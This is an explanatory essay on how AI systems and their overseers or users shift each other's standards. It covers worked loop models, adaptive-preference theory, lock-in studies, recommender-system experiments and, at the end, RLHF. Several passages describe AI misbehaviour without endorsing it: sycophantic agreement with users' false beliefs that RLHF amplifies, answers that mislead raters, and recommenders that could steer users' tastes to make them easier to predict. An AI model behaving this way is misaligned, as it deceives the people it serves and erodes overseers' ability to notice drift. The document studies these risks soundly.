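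Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimum typically the more desirable target because it has the lowest risk. This is reasonable for a navigation service that needs accurate travel times, but a recommender that followed the same advice would experiment on its users to learn which changes in their tastes make them easier to predict. The platform could also use the two trials at 0.25 and 0.27 to calculate that 70 percent of viewers would like horror under a neutral model, but the performative risk gives it no reason to do so.

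## When the loop of revision and influence settles, cycles or drifts

Retraining theory is about whether a model comes to match the data it produces. That is not enough for revising objectives, because an overseer and a system can come to match each other at a point the overseer would once have rejected. We need to determine separately whether a revision loop settles, where it settles, and whether the overseer can tell from the revision signal alone.

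### A loop small enough to solve by hand

The following model is an illustration and does not come from a published source. An editor decides how sensational the headlines on a news site should be, and a system writes them. The editor's state h is a single number, the amount of sensation they want, and their original standard is h₀ = 1. At each revision the editor sets the objective θ to the current h. The headlines then pull the editor's taste toward gθ + d. The amplification g is above 1 if the system exaggerates what the editor asks for, and d is a constant push, perhaps from a click target. By the next revision the editor's standard is

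next h = a·h₀ + b·h + c·(gθ + d)

Here a is the pull of the original standard, b is the persistence of the current one, and c is the system's influence. Because θ = h at each revision, the loop reduces to

next h = a·h₀ + c·d + m·h, where m = b + c·g

Every loop in the table starts at h = 1. The first four rows use a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The last two rows use a = 0, b = 0.7 and c = 0.3, so the original standard has no pull.

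| Setting | m | After 1 round | After 10 | After 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, d = 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| g = 1, d = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 1.74 | Settles at 1.75 |
| g = 1.5, d = 0 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 2.20 | 2.92 | Settles at 4 |
| g = 2, d = 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.78 | 18.2 | Grows without limit |
| No anchor, g = 1, d = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays wherever it is |
| No anchor, g = 1, d = 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 2.5 | 4 | Rises by 0.15 a round for ever |

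The first and fifth rows look alike until something disturbs the editor. If an unusual news week raises h to 2, the anchored editor's h falls to 1.8, 1.64 and 1.51 on its way back to 1, while the unanchored editor's h stays at 2. Without an anchor, small disturbances therefore accumulate. If each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the unanchored editor's h reaches 1 after a hundred rounds, which is as large as the original value of h. With the anchor, it never exceeds 0.17.

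Three of the loops begin with the same correction, from 1 to 1.15. One settles at 1.75, another at 4, and the third never settles, so the size of an early correction is a poor predictor of the eventual shift.

### Settling is not the same as recovering

If m is not 1, the loop has one resting point:

h* = (a·h₀ + c·d) ÷ (1 − m)

Each round multiplies the distance from h* by m, so the loop settles from any starting point if and only if m lies between −1 and 1. This is a simple case of the contraction condition for retraining, εβ/γ < 1. For a squared loss, β equals γ, and |m| corresponds to ε. If m is 1, the standard moves by a·h₀ + c·d every round, which is zero in the fifth row and 0.15 in the sixth.

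The contraction condition does not determine where the loop settles. In all these examples a, b and c add up to 1, so an editor who reads headlines at exactly the original standard keeps that standard. The distance between the resting point and the original standard is then

h* − h₀ = c·[(g − 1)·h₀ + d] ÷ (1 − m)

The bracket measures how far the headlines would miss the original standard if the editor asked for exactly that standard. The loop recovers the original standard only if the bracket is zero, unless the system has no influence. Dividing by 1 − m magnifies any miss, increasingly so as m approaches 1. With the anchored editor's weights, an amplification of 1.6 gives m = 0.98 and a resting point of 10, while at an amplification of 1.67 the loop no longer settles.

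Farina and Perdomo value performative stability because it prevents a runaway feedback loop, in which developers have to keep replacing a model that no longer fits. The loop that settles at 10 is stable in this sense, although the editor now wants ten times as much sensation as they did at first.

### What the overseer can tell from the signal

At each revision the editor can compare what they want now with the objective they set last time. The gap, next h − θ, is the correction they make, and it equals the change in h over the round. It is therefore zero at every resting point, including 1, 1.75 and 4. In the loop that ends at 1.75, the correction shrinks from 0.15 at the first revision to 0.02 at the tenth and 0.002 at the twentieth, while the editor moves further from the original standard.

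A full record of revisions would show that the standard had risen from 1 to 1.75, but not whether the editor had left their original standard or returned to it. Imagine another editor, whose original standard is 1.75 and who happens to be in an unusually sober mood, at 1, when the records begin. Their system adds no push. Their loop is

next h = 0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8·h = 0.35 + 0.8·h

The equation for the editor with the biased system is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.8·h, the same as for the other editor. Their two records are identical, even though one editor has recovered their standard and the other has lost it.

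The outputs contain information that the signal lacks. At the resting point of 1.75, the biased system writes headlines at 2.25. If the editor measured the headlines and adjusted θ until they matched the current h, the push would disappear and the standard would return to 1. The editor would have to measure headlines on the same scale as their own taste. The return to 1 also depends on the anchor, because an editor with a = 0 has nothing to return to and would stay at whatever standard they held when the checks began.

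### Overseers who push back

People sometimes react against what a system gives them. A negative c represents this *reactance*. Let a = 1.4, b = 0.2 and c = −0.6, which still add up to 1, and keep h₀ = 1 and d = 0. With g = 1, m is −0.4, so the standard overshoots a little each time but settles at 1.

With g = 2, m is −1 and the loop never settles. The editor asks for 1, gets headlines at 2, and is put off enough to ask for 0.4. The system then writes headlines at 0.8, the editor's appetite returns to 1, and the cycle repeats. A linear model cycles like this only if m is exactly −1. If m is lower, the swings keep widening. But real scales have limits, which turn widening swings into cycles. For example, if sensation can't fall below zero, the loop alternates between 0 and 1.4 when g = 2.5.

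An overseer can easily notice a cycle, since every revision reverses the last one, and can stop it by making smaller revisions. Suppose each revision moves θ only halfway from the old objective to the current standard. With g = 2, the standard then goes 1, 0.4, 0.64, 0.72, 0.71 and settles at 0.7. In general, halfway revision triples the reactance the loop can have and still settle, moving the limit on c·g from −(1 + b) to −3(1 + b).

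Gentler revision does not fix the other problems. For the loop to settle, m must still be below 1. The resting points also stay the same, because θ equals h at rest however slowly θ got there, so the editor who has stopped cycling still rests at 0.7 instead of 1.

### Can approved steps lead in a circle?

A standard measured by a single number can only go up or down. When the overseer cares about several attributes, a series of revisions might also pass through many states and return to where it began, even though the overseer approved every step. The guarantees for revision rule this out only if the overseer's utility function stays the same.

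The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, found that such circles cannot happen if preferences are *adaptive*. He wanted to know whether economists could still speak of progress when consumers' tastes depend on what they have been consuming. A state *induces* the preferences a person ends up with after living in it long enough. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y to x once used to y. A sequence of states is *improving* if the person prefers each state to the one before it, judged by the preferences that the earlier state induced.

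His main result has two directions:

- If preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence returns to its starting point. This requires preferences to be continuous, more of any good to be better, and some regularity in how tastes vary.
- If no improving sequence returns to its starting point, preferences are adaptive. This requires that a person's long-run choices at given prices not depend on their initial tastes. There is then a fixed function V such that an improving sequence leads from x to y exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x).

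In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker summarizes this as an "if and only if", but the result depends on extra conditions. He gives a counterexample with three options. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, yet the person would approve moving from A to B, then to C, then back to A. The regularity conditions exclude this case. For more than two goods, they require roughly that whenever two approved steps lead from x through y to z, a mixture of x and z could replace y. His theorem for tastes that adjust continuously, in *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), uses a stronger assumption that he calls smoothly adaptive preferences.

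A short proof is available if utility can be measured as a number. Let U(x; q) be the score that preferences q give to state x, and let qₓ be the preferences induced by x. Assume that people rate any state most highly when they are used to it. For an improving sequence x, y, z,

U(x; qₓ) < U(y; qₓ) ≤ U(y; q_y) < U(z; q_y) ≤ U(z; q_z)

The person approves each step, which gives the strict inequalities, and then gets used to the new state, which gives the other inequalities. So each new state scores higher under the preferences it induces than the previous state did under its own, and this score can't return to an earlier value. The argument relies on comparing scores from different versions of a person, as real-time reward does. Von Weizsäcker's general theorem avoids such comparisons and therefore requires the regularity conditions.

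Circles do occur when familiarity makes a state less attractive. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive". For example, if headlines stay at 0, the reactant editor's standard rises to 1.75, so they would approve a move to 2. If headlines then stay at 2, their standard falls to 0.25, and they would approve a move back to 0. Boredom can also cause circles.

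A circle can also leave a person worse off. Someone who strictly prefers each step would still take it if they had to give up a little to do so. After one lap they would be back in the original state, minus what they gave up, which is worse by every standard they held along the way. Von Weizsäcker's conditions exclude this too, because if an improving sequence led to a poorer version of the starting point, restoring what was lost would be one more approved step and would complete a circle.

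### Why there may be no way back

For an overseer, this is a limited guarantee. Adaptive preferences prevent circles, but they do not ensure that the original overseer would have approved of the result. Another invented example makes the difference concrete. A reader's feed contains short clips and long articles. The reader judges a new feed by adding two ratios, and prefers a lower total:

(usual minutes of clips ÷ offered minutes of clips) + (usual minutes of articles ÷ offered minutes of articles)

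Keeping the usual feed always scores 2, so the reader approves any change that scores less than 2.

| Daily minutes of clips and articles | Score by the previous feed's habits | Score by the original habits | Clips × articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | – | 2 | 2,500 |
| 70 and 40 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2,800 |
| 90 and 33 | 1.99 | 2.07 | 2,970 |
| 110 and 28 | 1.997 | 2.24 | 3,080 |

The reader approves all three changes, although with their original habits they would have rejected the third and fourth feeds. These preferences are adaptive, and the last column serves as V. If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every approved change must raise the product of clips and articles.

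No series of approved changes leads from 3,080 back to 2,500, for the same reason that the reader can't cycle. A reader used to the last feed gives the original one a score of 2.76 and rejects it. An overseer who wanted to keep the option of returning would have to save the earlier standard and give it some weight, because judging only by their current standard, they would always reject a return.

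The reader would have refused to go directly from the first feed to the last, but accepted the same change in three steps. More frequent revision, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees favour, may therefore make an overseer more likely to accept a change they would have refused in a single step.

Von Weizsäcker takes a more favourable view of such sequences. His *Improvement Axiom* holds that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even if they know their tastes will change, as long as they expect never to return to the start. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for alcohol or tobacco, where people also value what they are used to. He adds that a planner who treated V as a person's true interest could use it to justify coercion. In the example,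 V ranks the last feed above the original, so the planner could impose the last feed at once on a reader who objects.

### When the right standard keeps moving

The editor's original standard was fixed, and a successful loop returned to it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies people for whom the appropriate standard changes over time. Each user has values V, which adjust at rate w toward a norm E that suits current conditions. Each user also has a personal assistant, which keeps a running average M of the user's values, updates it at rate λ, and pulls the user toward it with strength α:

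change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

In the full model, users also imitate their neighbours and explore at random. In the equations, α measures how much the assistant influences the user, though the paper calls it "alignment strength". The assistant pulls users only toward their own past and has no aim of its own.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proves that this system is stable for all positive parameter values. If the norm moves at a constant speed v, the user eventually trails it by v(α + λ)/(λw), and the user and the assistant differ by v/λ. The table uses the paper's default rates, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and gives both distances as the number of steps the norm takes to cover them.

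| Assistant's influence (α) | User's lag behind the norm | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

The gap between user and assistant doesn't depend on α. A user who checks whether the assistant understands them finds the same small discrepancy whether they are 20 steps behind or 120. In the model, people also decide how much to use the assistant based only on this gap, so they keep relying on it however far behind both have fallen. The paper calls this a "trust trap".

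The same thing can happen when users mostly influence one another. Suppose the norm is fixed at +1 for one group and −1 for another, and users copy members of the other group as strongly as they learn from experience. By the paper's formula, the groups settle at +⅓ and −⅓. Every assistant then matches its user exactly, but every user is two-thirds of a unit from the values that suit their circumstances.

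Norms may also follow what people currently value, in which case the lag slows the norms too. If norms respond to people as fast as people respond to norms, the norms move at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. With an assistant, they move at a third of that speed when α = 0.1 and a seventh when α = 0.5.

The paper's stability theorem implies that a single sudden change of norms delays users with strongly influential assistants but does not trap them. The paper describes these users as trapped on the basis of a simulation that ends 120 steps after the change. In a rough calculation for one user with the default rates, about 37 percent of the displacement remains after 120 steps when α is 0.5, compared with 6 percent when α is 0.1, and both continue to shrink.

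The finding that more influence always makes users worse off follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, which define E as the best place to be and allow assistants only to pull people backward. The basic model has no term for an assistant that helps its user adapt by telling them about changed conditions. The paper also acknowledges that norms sometimes move in harmful directions, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an anchor to the past could then protect people. As a remedy, it proposes weakening the assistant's influence when the user is far from E, but a real assistant would need to estimate E from indirect signs, which brings back the problem of knowing the right standard.

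### Loops that amplify confidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies beliefs rather than preferences. It proposes that people and language models reinforce each other's views until a population holds a narrow set of possibly false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

In the formal model, N − 1 users and one language model try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each user makes a new measurement with an independent random error. The language model combines the users' current beliefs, discounting the confidence of each by a factor λ₁, and broadcasts its answer. The users combine this answer with their own measurements, discounting its confidence by λ₂. They mistakenly treat the answer as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on what they told the language model earlier.

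To see what happens, follow one unit of a user's confidence. The model adds λ₁ units to its own, each user picks up λ₂ times that amount, and all N − 1 users report back. After a full circuit, the original unit has become

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this product is at most 1, beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so new evidence eventually counts for almost nothing. The probability that beliefs converge to the correct value is then zero. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1. (As printed, the theorem refers to each user's private average, which always converges to the truth. It makes sense only for the combined beliefs.)

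In the editor's loop, a multiplier above 1 made the standard run away. Here it makes confidence in the beliefs run away, which freezes them. A frozen belief may still be very nearly right. By a rough calculation with 100 users and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.2, its typical error is about 6 percent of the error in a single measurement, because it averages many people's early measurements. The danger is greater if users begin with a shared bias, which the model excludes by making their errors independent. Qiu and colleagues also caution that people may trust each source less as groups grow, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in.

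They then simulated the loop with 100 artificial agents, all run on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each round, they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, that had read and summarized all their opinions. Opinions became less diverse on all four topics and gathered near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

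The simulation shows that such a loop can homogenize language-model agents, but the experimenters told the agents how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived during the runs. The formal model also doesn't account for the convergence to extremes, because it combines beliefs only by averaging them. That convergence may result from how GPT-4.1-Nano summarizes opinions, and the simulation doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

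Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo.

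They also tested whether the trend changed direction when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine. An analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, which controlled for who was writing, estimated a decline on all six measures of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

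These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations also fit. A new version may attract different tasks, and someone who asks about fewer moral or political subjects has not necessarily become more certain about any of them. The analysis also assumes that each new version had learned from people influenced by earlier versions, which cannot be verified from the conversations alone. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why diversity dropped at the switches. They suggest testing the effect with a browser extension that randomly alters the chatbot answers people see.

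## Measured effects of recommender systems on users

For more than a decade, researchers have run randomized experiments that change what a recommender system shows some users and compare them with users whose recommendations are unchanged. The results leave little doubt that recommenders affect what people click, watch and follow. Effects on what people want are harder to show, because someone who is offered different items will choose different items even if their tastes stay the same. Lasting changes are harder still to show, and few of the experiments were designed to detect them.

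### How Google measured a learned response

Google's search-advertising team designed an experiment that separates users' immediate response to a change from what they learn over time. If a results page carries more ads, clicks change at once because the page is different. They may change again over the following months as users learn to ignore ads ("ads blindness") or learn that ads are worth a look ("ads sightedness"). The team wanted to measure only the learned effect, which is often much smaller than the immediate one, and the immediate effect also varies with the seasons and with other updates (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Statistical adjustment failed to isolate the learned effect, so the team changed the experiment.

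Two groups of users, identified by their browser cookies, see different ads, typically for about three months. Then, in a *post-period*, both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw earlier.

A second method gives results while the test is still running. Each day, a new random sample of ordinary users sees the experimental ads for that day only. They see the same pages as the long-term group, but only the long-term group has had time to learn. If, for example, the newcomers click on 5 percent of the ads and the long-term group on 4 percent, long exposure has cut people's willingness to click by a fifth.

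Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate. According to the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the change. The researchers measured quality by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

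This is strong evidence that a system can change how its users respond to it, but weaker evidence that it can change their preferences. People who learn that the ads are usually useless ignore them but still want the same things from a search. In the terms used earlier, the change is probably in what people notice.

Google then included users' learned response in its objective. The team built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, and used it to judge proposed changes to the ads system. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to include each ad's long-term effect, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that users and the business benefited.

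An objective of this kind rewards the system for changing people, since an ad scores higher if it leaves them more willing to click on later ads. Here the easiest way to increase that willingness was to show better ads, so the longer horizon helped users, as it does in the clickbait example. The team had little data because each data point took a study of about three months. They also found changes to the page's design much harder to model than changes to the ads.

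Learning can also make a short test misleading. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page in which a button that used to open the Outlook website opened the Mail app instead. The difference in clicks between the new button and the old one shrank rapidly from day to day, although users' taste in email had not changed. The researchers believe that confused users kept clicking, hoping to reach the old page, and gradually learned that it was gone. They stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying people further.

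### Different menus lead to different choices

A recommender can also change people's choices without teaching them anything, by changing the options they see. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations taken from YouTube. A balanced version offered two videos from the same side as the last one and two from the other side, while a slanted version offered three from the same side and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and surveys a week before and immediately afterwards measured each person's views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

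The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. But random choices would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted menus contained more videos from one side. The menus could therefore explain the change in viewing without any change in taste. Every group chose 4 to 5 points more videos from its own side than chance would produce, but this was true with both kinds of menu.

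Participants' opinions hardly changed, and nearly all the estimated effects on attitudes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. The smallest effect each study could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval excludes effects above 0.04, which is equivalent to 16 percent of them moving one step on every five-point question.

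Moderates assigned a conservative starting video, followed by slanted recommendations, came out slightly more conservative than those assigned a liberal one. The survey could therefore detect persuasion, so insensitive questions don't explain the earlier result. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable effect compared with the constant one.

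The obvious weakness is that one session can't show what a thousand would do. Suppose each session shifts opinion by 0.01, too little for the study to detect. If the shifts are permanent, fifty sessions add up to 0.5, or half the scale. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new session, the total never exceeds 0.02. The two cases look the same after a single session. The imitation site also based its recommendations on the last video rather than a person's wider viewing history, so it could not keep adapting to someone as YouTube might.

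### Three months on Facebook and one week on X

Two large studies from the 2020 US election, run by academics with Meta, lasted longer. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) followed 23,377 adult Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers cut the content that the treated group saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. The other study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Reducing reshared posts didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that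 social media polarizes us overblown?*.

These results are evidence against ordinary feed ranking quickly causing large changes in people's politics. They are weaker evidence about people who are new to a feed, because the participants were existing users who may have already adjusted to the algorithm. The like-minded study also ran its final surveys during the treatment, so it could not show whether any shift would last after the treatment ended.

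Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a much narrower change to the feed and did find an effect. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer before the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or inserted extra ones for a week. Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91 percent compared with an unaltered feed, and inserting extra ones raised it by 23 percent.

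The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt toward supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. People with less hostile feeds were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people with more hostile feeds were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The final version of the paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), describes the shift as two points. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of growing animosity in the United States, which sounds larger than two points out of 100. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two treatments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, which strengthens the evidence for an effect. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the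 extension on their experience, so they were probably not giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

It is unknown how long the coldness or warmth lasted, because nobody asked participants about it again. The evidence on how long the emotional effects lasted is ambiguous. In short surveys inside the feed, less hostile feeds lowered anger by 5.1 points out of 100 and sadness by 3.7, while more hostile feeds raised them by 5.1 and 4.4. The survey afterwards showed no significant difference, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But in that survey, people rated from memory, on a five-point scale, how they had felt while reading social media over the previous week. A real difference during the treatment should have appeared in those ratings too, so the question may have been too coarse to detect it.

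It also matters whether a platform gains from showing hostile posts. The 2024 version of the paper found no measurable effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on the site. If so, an objective that rewards time spent would favour the more hostile feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most direct evidence on whether the effects of a feed algorithm reverse when it is switched off comes from X, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic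 one. The researchers compared people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched it off with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ on an outcome. For attitudes, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
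|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, except the zero in the last row, and no effect of switching it off was significant. In the raw answers from people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who did not switch. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president was 40.9 percent among those who switched and 33.4 percent among those who did not.

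These are changes in opinion, not just in clicks, and the policy priorities are a fairly close measure of what people want. The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

Switching the algorithm off did not make long-standing users less conservative, which it should have done if the algorithm had made them more conservative and that effect wore off without it. A rough calculation from the published estimate and its P value gives a 95 percent interval of −0.03 to 0.06 for the combined attitudes. The results therefore rule out an average reversal within seven weeks of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, which is a quarter of the effect of switching the algorithm on.

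However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The users who switched it off were a separate group, and the algorithm may never have changed their views. They had mostly kept X's default setting, while the users who switched it on had previously chosen the chronological feed and were on average slightly older and more likely to have a college education. The difference in results remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

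The study provides evidence for a mechanism that would make the effects last. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7 percent compared with 8.0 percent). People who switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts as those who left it on.

Gauthier and colleagues then compared what the chronological feed contained for each group. Like Google's post-period, this comparison applies the same setting to everyone. For people whom the experiment had exposed to the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher. So even after returning to a chronological feed, these people would have kept seeing part of what the algorithm had introduced.

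An opinion can thus persist because the person's taste has changed lastingly, or because the accounts they follow keep reinforcing it. In the second case, the opinion might drift back if they unfollowed those accounts, as in the taste models where people return to their original tastes once the recommendations stop. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a platform that treats follows as a signal of what people want.

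Other systems may retain less of a user's history. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which automated accounts first imitated the browsing of real users. Once an account with an extremist history began watching moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting that history. Because automated accounts have no opinions, the experiment measured how past viewing affects recommendations, not whether users' opinions recover.

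### Why the results differ, and what they miss

X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties, although a week of reranking did. By a similar rough calculation, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for switching the algorithm on rules out an effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations on their combined measure of partisanship and hostility. The two findings are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues reranked only the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas switching between feeds changes many things, some of which may cancel out. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain makes a similar point about the earlier null results, but adds that the reranking experiment took place at the most heated stage of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

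The choice of outcomes also limits what these feed experiments can show. Party loyalty is one of a person's more stable attitudes, and few Americans were probably still undecided about Donald Trump by the autumn of 2020. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but none in partisanship, which suggests that newer or less central opinions shift more easily. Tastes in music or clothing might shift more easily still. None of these experiments measured such tastes, so their null results are weak evidence that entertainment or shopping recommendations leave people's preferences unchanged.

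Experiments that randomize individuals also miss effects that reach everyone on the platform, such as changes in what people post because of the algorithm. Suppose that ranking makes users 2 degrees colder toward the other party through the posts it selects, and another 5 degrees colder because writers have learned that angry posts get attention. Moving one person to a chronological feed removes only the first effect, because the posts in that feed are just as angry. The experiment would measure only 2 degrees of a 7-degree effect. Hohnhold and colleagues note the same problem in advertising, where experiments on users can't capture how advertisers and publishers react. Liu and colleagues likewise held the supply of videos largely fixed, although creators respond to what a platform rewards.

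Paying people to leave a platform altogether is a stronger treatment, but it doesn't solve this problem. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment of this kind during France's 2022 presidential election. Its results, pooled with those of earlier studies, suggest that leaving Facebook raises well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. The recommender's share of that effect is unknown, because people who leave lose their friends' posts as well as the ranking. They also still live among people who stayed on Facebook.

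Individual experiments also leave out most of the retraining loop. A platform trains its model on the behaviour of all its users, so a shift in the tastes of a few thousand participants hardly changes the model. Google's ad study came closest to covering the full loop, because the company measured how users had changed and then rebuilt its ranking formula around the result.

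## Language models trained on human approval

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A language model writes each answer for the person who will judge it, so it has many more ways to earn a good rating than a recommender, which chooses among items that other people have made.

Training on human approval can go wrong in two ways. An answer may mislead a rater, for instance by sounding more certain than the facts allow. This puts an error into one revision signal, but the rater's standards stay the same, and they would withdraw their approval if they learned the truth. Repeated use of a model may also change a person's standards, so that they give different revision signals from then on and would stand by their new judgments. Most of the evidence on language models concerns misled raters.

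### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same prompt (the user's message) and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the common Bradley-Terry version,

probability that raters prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

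Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that raters prefer y 73 percent of the time.

The reward model is a proxy objective, and the comparisons are the revision signal. In the last step, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers may also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ordinary conversations.

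Because the score predicts approval, it rises with whatever raters tend to approve of. That includes accuracy and clarity, but may also include *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter people more than the facts or good judgment support. Persuasive writing can also raise the score if raters approve of conclusions that the answer has just convinced them of.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

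Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the prompt states or implies. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(κ·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r(y) is the answer's reward and κ measures optimization pressure.

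Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user's mistake. Let m₁ be the average of e^(κ·r) over the agreeing answers and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. As an invented example, take a user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and suppose that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another.

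| Optimization pressure (κ) | Agreement scores 1 point more, p = 20% | Agreement scores 1 point less, p = 20% | Agreement scores 1 point more, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 0.5% | 36% |

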